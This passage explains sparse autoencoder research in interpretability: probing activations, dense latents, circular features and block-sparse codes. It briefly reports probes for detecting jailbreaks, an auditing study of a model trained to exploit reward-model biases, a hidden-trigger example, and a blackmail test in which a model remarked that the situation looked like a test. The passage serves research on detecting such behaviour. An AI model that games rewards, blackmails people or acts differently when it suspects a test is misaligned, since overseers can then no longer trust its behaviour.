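A latent can be accurate on one set of examples and still miss part of a concept. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent separated the English examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase. Other latents may well have represented the French phrase, but nothing in the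 English training data would have led the probe to select them.

Leaving information out can occasionally help. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent matched the vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did, because a single latent is too inflexible to fit labelling errors. The two were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

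In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on other datasets and new jailbreaks.

| Probe | Training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
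| About 20 latents | good | distinctly worse |
| One latent | poor | poor |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, although several members later released *Gemma Scope 2*. They still found SAEs useful for debugging data. For example, the latents revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. Removing them may have made the comparison harder for the SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have relied on those differences and failed on the new data.

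### Removed, spread out or never used

A weak SAE probe does not prove that the code has lost the information. The code may contain it in a form that a probe with 16 or 20 latents cannot use. To check, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. For a probe with weights *w*,

*w* · *x*′ = Σᵢ (*w* · *dᵢ*) *fᵢ* + constant

where *fᵢ* is the activation of latent *i* and *dᵢ* is its decoder column. A linear probe on the reconstruction is therefore also a linear probe on all the latents at once. If it works and a probe on a few latents does not, the information is in the code but spread over many latents.

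On the new datasets and jailbreaks, probes on the reconstructions also did significantly worse than probes on the original activations. The SAEs evidently removed something useful for detecting harmful requests. This doesn't quite prove that the code lacks it, because an SAE has more latents than the activations have dimensions, and two different codes can have the same reconstruction. For example, if one latent's direction is the sum of two others, activating that latent gives the same vector as activating the other two. A probe on all the latents could distinguish these codes even though a probe on the reconstruction could not.

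The model may also never have used the missing information. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. The linear probe may add up many related signals, like the 100 hints in the earlier example, in a combination that no later layer computes. The SAE could then be describing the model correctly, although a probe on the original activations would still detect harmful requests better.

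Raising L0 may help. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while the number of latents made little difference. This agrees with the evidence that many SAEs have too low an L0. But reducing reconstruction error in other ways may not help. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, removing the dominant direction improved reconstruction but changed the average accuracy of probes with 20 latents by less than one percentage point. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

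### Training a code to keep what probes need

Sparse codes with the same reconstruction error can keep different information. In the opening example, a code with *K* = 3 has to drop either the third or the fourth concept, which both have strength 1. The error and the L0 are the same either way, but a probe for the third concept works only if the code keeps that concept. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a general version of this and adds a term to the SAE's loss that measures what linear probes can still read.

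The added term compares two sets of probes on a batch of tokens. One predicts a target, which is a list with one number per token, from the original activations *X*. The other predicts the same target from the reconstructions *X*′. Both use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. If *p*(*X*, *y*) stands for the predictions of the best probe for target *y*, the loss is, apart from a constant factor,

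*L* = *E* + *γ* × Σ ‖*p*(*X*, *y*) − *p*(*X*′, *y*)‖² / Σ ‖*p*(*X*, *y*)‖²

where *E* is the relative reconstruction error and the sums run over many targets. The targets can be random, which protects linear readouts in general, or a researcher can choose them to protect particular concepts.

The new term reduces the advantage of strong signals. For a direction with strength *σ* over the batch, leaving it out costs *σ*² in squared error but only (*σ*²/(*σ*² + *c*))² in the new term, where *c* depends on the ridge penalty. With *c* = 1, the costs are:

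| Strength | Cost in squared error | Cost in the new term |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Dropping the strongest concept adds 16 times as much squared error as dropping a weak one, but increases the new term only about 3.5 times as much. Both measures still rank the concepts in the same order. In a simplified setting that limits only the number of directions, Deshpande shows that random targets never cause a weaker direction to replace a stronger one. A researcher who wanted to keep a concept of strength 1 instead of one of strength 4 would have to give it at least 3.5 times the weight.

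On artificial data, choosing targets that protected a set of weak features reduced the distortion of probes for those features by about a quarter, without raising reconstruction error. Deshpande then used random targets to train three SAEs on GPT-2 Small, each paired with an ordinary SAE that had the same starting weights and data. The new term reduced the distortion of linear probes by 10.6–11.4% and slightly lowered reconstruction error. About two thirds of random targets were clearly easier to predict from the new SAEs' reconstructions than from the ordinary SAEs', and about a tenth were clearly harder.

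The benefit depended on how the code was used. When Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with the ordinary SAEs. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task that requires choosing the correct name from two. GPT-2's later layers cannot adjust to a changed representation the way a newly trained probe can. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents also became very slightly worse. The method can therefore keep information in the code without making it easier to find in individual latents.

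### Describing activations in words

Activations can be encoded readably as ordinary text as well as by a short list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method, developed at Anthropic, starts from two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error. The method doesn't limit the number of active units, but each description has fewer than 500 tokens, which still limits how much information can reach the reconstructor.

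The objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so both copies first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This was enough to explain 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

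These percentages are not directly comparable with those for SAEs, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scaled every activation vector to length 1. The descriptions therefore do not have to convey the vector's original length. They leave 20–40% of the variance of the scaled vectors unexplained. Some of this may be information that the model cannot express in text. The researchers give the example of a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, which other methods might detect.

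Unlike a sparse code, the text can also contain specific false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. The verbaliser might also infer things that are not in the activation vector, and a simple linear encoder has less capacity to do this.

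But descriptions can express concepts for which an SAE has no latent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to its training data. They could succeed with the descriptions, but an SAE did not reliably help. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because the verbaliser that produced them began as a copy of the model under investigation and so already had its knowledge of those biases.

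The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those from a later layer's verbaliser included individual biases but not the general idea behind them. The method becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens because it generates hundreds of tokens about each activation vector.

Descriptions can miss even a concept that is explicit in the model's output. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, some of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention this.

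## Are some of a model's variables dense by nature?

A sparse code works well for a concept that is absent from most tokens, such as Martin Luther King. Other variables, such as a token's position in its sentence or how certain the model's prediction is, have a value on every token. If a model tracks these variables, a sparse code must use some of its few nonzero entries to represent them on every token.

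SAEs produce some latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens, even though their training favours sparsity. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some researchers have treated them as faults and added penalties to remove them.

### Removing the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the language model's activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. When they set that subspace to zero in the activations and trained a new SAE on the result, virtually no dense latents formed. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had many dense latents. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and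 longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

This rules out the possibility that SAE training creates dense latents regardless of the data, but it does not show that the language model uses what those latents represent. If a layer contained strong random noise in a few directions, an SAE would probably learn dense latents to reconstruct the noise, and those latents would also disappear once someone removed those directions.

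### Why they come in opposite pairs

Most of the latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

*sᵢ* = maxⱼ cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*) × cos(*dᵢ*, *dⱼ*)

where *e* is a latent's encoder row and *d* its decoder column. If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. For most latents above the 30% mark, the score was over 0.9.

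The pairs exist because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose that a variable *v* can have either sign and that the model stores it along the direction *d*. An SAE can write it as

*vd* = max(*v*, 0) × *d* + max(−*v*, 0) × (−*d*)

One latent represents positive values of *v* and the other represents negative values, so at most one is active at a time. For *v* = 2, their activations are 2 and 0, and for *v* = −1.5, they are 0 and 1.5. If *v* is normally distributed around zero, each latent is active on half of all tokens, or on 16% if its threshold is one standard deviation. A single latent could represent *v* if the encoder added a large constant and the decoder subtracted it, but that latent would be active on every token. Using two latents makes *v* look sparser than it is, because *v* has a value even on tokens where both are off.

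### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by automatic tests.

| Kind | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Topic | the current subject of the text | steering shifts the text the right way in over 75% of changes |
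| Entropy | directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | over 0.2 of the encoder row lies in the ten weakest such directions |
| First letter | the initial of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Part of speech | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 |
| Main component | the direction of greatest variance | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

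Latents for parts of speech and for position within a sentence or paragraph occur mostly in early layers, topic latents in middle layers, and entropy and first-letter latents near the output. The paragraph latents were unaffected by extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs rather than newline characters.

First letters are less clearly dense by nature. Of the 114 latents in layer 25 that promoted or suppressed tokens with a shared initial, only 21 were dense. A latent for words starting with "r" was active on 16% of tokens, while a more specific one for words starting with "br" was active on 0.6%. The main-component latents are the weakest case, because nobody has found a meaning for them.

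Most of these tests rely on correlations or on the SAE's weights. For the topic and entropy latents, Sun and colleagues also changed the activations.

### Steering the topic

Topic latents stay active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often switches when the subject changes. In one text, one latent of a pair in layer 12 seemed to be active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to split between healthcare and a press conference.

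To test such pairs, Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue a text once without interference and once steered towards each latent in the pair. To steer the model, they removed the pair's directions and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model then compared each continuation with phrases from the same text that had activated each latent, and either chose the closer set or answered "unclear".

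Sun and colleagues counted the cases in which steering changed the verdict. If steering did nothing, about half of these changes should go in the intended direction. For several pairs in the middle layers, more than three quarters did. They considered only pairs with at least 40 changes. The probability that 30 or more of 40 changes would go in the intended direction by chance is about one in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation even though they looked at many pairs.

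What the latents represent is much less certain. For the best pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2–5% of cases when the example phrases came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works like a register, storing whichever idea is current, so its meaning changes from text to text. They acknowledge that it could also represent one abstract property that is hard to put into words.

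The jump in unclear verdicts does little to decide between these explanations, because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble phrases about a podcast, whatever the latent means. Descriptions are similarly inconclusive. Given passages from a single text, a language model described one of the latents as responding to a particular band, but given passages from several texts, it offered only vague phrases such as "lists or enumerations of related items". Any description based on one text may fit that text too closely. A description that predicts which subject goes with which side in a new text would be better evidence for an abstract property.

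### The entropy of the output

The case for the entropy latents is stronger because the experiment tested a specific mechanism. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Some directions of the residual stream contribute almost nothing to the scores of these tokens but account for a substantial part of the vector's length.

They can still make the model less certain of its prediction through RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size before the model computes the scores. Suppose the vector has a component of 3 that favours one of two tokens, and a component of 4 in a direction with no direct effect on either score. The vector's length is 5, so normalisation reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the first component would become 1. If the gap between the two scores is four times the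 normalised first component, the favoured token has a probability of 92% with the second component and 98% without it.

Sun and colleagues removed the directions of entropy latents from the residual stream and compared the effect with that of 50 random latents. Several entropy latents had a far larger effect on entropy than the random ones, and removing one pair lowered it, as in the example. The effect became much smaller when they froze RMSNorm's scaling factor at its original value. The model therefore seems to use this direction to regulate its confidence, mainly through normalisation. Other entropy latents had a negligible effect, so they may have a different role.

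These six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even a real dense variable may not have its own latent. If two variables *a* and *b* both have a value on almost every token, latents for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* can reconstruct them as well as latents for *a* and *b* can, and the sparsity rule does little to favor either pair.

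### Days on a circle

Position and confidence could each fit on a line, but some variables need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed a test for these in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a location reduces to two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds reduce to one feature per breed, because a dog usually has only one breed. A circle is not reducible, because its two coordinates are rarely zero, so they are usually active together, and they are not independent, since knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other.

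Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around a circle. This arrangement is useful for arithmetic because moving two days ahead is always a rotation by about 103 degrees, even from Saturday to Monday. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles for such calculations.

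But a circle of seven points need not represent a continuous variable. Engels and colleagues had reported that words for early and late times of day shift the representation of a day of the week towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that named a time and a day. The time moved the day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, but pushing them in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

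Gupta and colleagues also found that small changes had less effect near the seven days than between them, and that days in ordinary text formed seven clusters. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If they are right, a code with one latent per day would miss the order of the days but would not break up anything continuous.

### Counting characters

The count of characters in a line of text is closer to a continuous variable. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends, so it must know how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions.)

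The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in these averages. A linear probe can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe does not prove that a model stores a variable along a line. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would need an enormous range of values, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with a smaller range and fewer dimensions.

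The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. One attention head rotates the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes their dot product largest when the line is nearly full. Replacing the activations within the six dimensions with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing these dimensions had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline.

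Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse dictionary, a crosscoder with 10 million latents, ten of which represent this curve. Each of these ten is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at once. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models, and that automatic descriptions of the latents often miss their role in counting.

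### How a sparse code tiles a circle

The simplest example of this division of labour, known as tiling, is a circle of radius 1. Four latents that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point exactly, but nearly every point needs two of them. If only one latent may be active, the error depends on the angle between the point and the nearest latent, so more latents give a smaller error. An L1 penalty also favours more latents, because the activations needed to reconstruct a point exactly have a smaller sum when the latents on either side of it are closer together.

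| Latents, evenly spaced | Average squared error with one active | Average sum of activations for an exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1-penalised SAEs on such a circle and found this gradual improvement. The 24 latents look like 24 separate concepts, each active on a narrow range of angles. The list of latents doesn't show that they belong together, which ones are neighbours, or that the last is next to the first.

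Tiling also makes steering unreliable. Suppose the model is at (1, 0) and a researcher adds the latent for (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and is only halfway to the intended angle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer this as one reason steering with single latents often fails. They also suggest that tiling explains some of the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds, since many sets of tiles cover the same circle equally well.

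Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days, years and colours. Every SAE spread each concept over more latents than the concept has dimensions, with partly overlapping ranges, instead of using a small fixed group of latents for the whole concept. For years, some latents followed the decade and others were active every ten years, on the same final digit. To group the latents that belong to the same concept, Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures of how latents are related. Measures based on which latents are active together separated three known concepts best. Similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate them.

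Tiling may also use up latents that rarer features need. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one common curved feature took so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. But this simulation assumed that extra tiles keep reducing the loss. When the researchers let the feature's strength vary as well as its angle, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Sun and colleagues found the same opposite pairs. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the character count into similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not keep adding tiles for it.

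### A poor assumption or a poor unit

These results may mean that sparsity is the wrong assumption for some variables. Every token has a position in its sentence, so a better SAE won't make that variable rare. The retraining test supports this reading, as does the entropy experiment, in which the model used a direction that is active much of the time. According to the study of SAE errors by Engels and colleagues, Gao and colleagues also speculated that the error that remains as SAEs get larger comes from activations with a denser structure.

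*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that sparsity suppresses variation spread over many dimensions. Its model has one stable direction of strength *a* and random variation of total size *b*, spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. The variation in each of these directions has a typical strength of *b*/√(*k* − 1), which is 0.3 when *b* = 3 and *k* = 101. If *a* = 2, a threshold of 1 keeps the stable signal and removes almost all of the variation, even though the variation has more than twice the squared length of the stable signal. The code would indicate that the language model is reasoning but contain little information about how one piece of reasoning differs from another.

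The other reading is that few variables are active at a time, but some of them need more than one latent. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups latents into blocks. Its code keeps the *k* blocks whose coordinate vectors *z* have the largest length ‖*z*‖ and sets all other blocks to zero. Within an active block, every coordinate can be non-zero and have either sign, so two coordinates can represent any point on a circle exactly, and no variable needs a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions.

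On artificial data made of lines, circles and other shapes, the blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In DINOv3, a vision model, codes with blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in fewer bits than an SAE did. Part of the saving comes from specifying which units are active. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000, each with three dimensions, takes 78 bits, while specifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes 239. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks still used only about three on average. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a single block represented curves of every orientation, which earlier studies had found divided among many neurons or latents.

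An independent test by Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, was less favourable. On 128 artificial features, average recovery was 0.77 with blocks and 0.36 with an SAE. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. Some shapes still split between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. But Jerpelea and Ananthram failed to train a code with blocks of different sizes. In real vision models, most features remained split among several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about objects in images to make blocks more coherent.

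In other proposals, the number of units used depends on the data. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, add noise to each latent at a learned level *σ*. The network multiplies the latent by 1 − *σ*, so a latent that contains only noise contributes almost nothing. The number of active latents can then vary with the number of dimensions each input needs. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) includes a version with no sparsity penalty, whose latents describe subspaces. The first latent in that version responds to possessive pronouns such as "their", and 99% of its activations are close to zero even without the penalty.

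The evidence favours larger units for curved variables that are present only some of the time, although most of it comes from artificial data and vision models. Blocks don't help with variables that are always present, because a block for a token's position, for example, would take one of the *k* places on every token. A mixed code avoids this by giving such variables a separate part with no limit on activity. Sun and colleagues call for this kind of design. Skip transcoders already work this way, and so does Delisle and Tan's separate treatment of the dominant direction.

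Without a sparsity rule, the dense part of such a code has no privileged basis, so researchers would still have to identify its variables by other means, as Sun and colleagues did with text positions and the entropy of the output.
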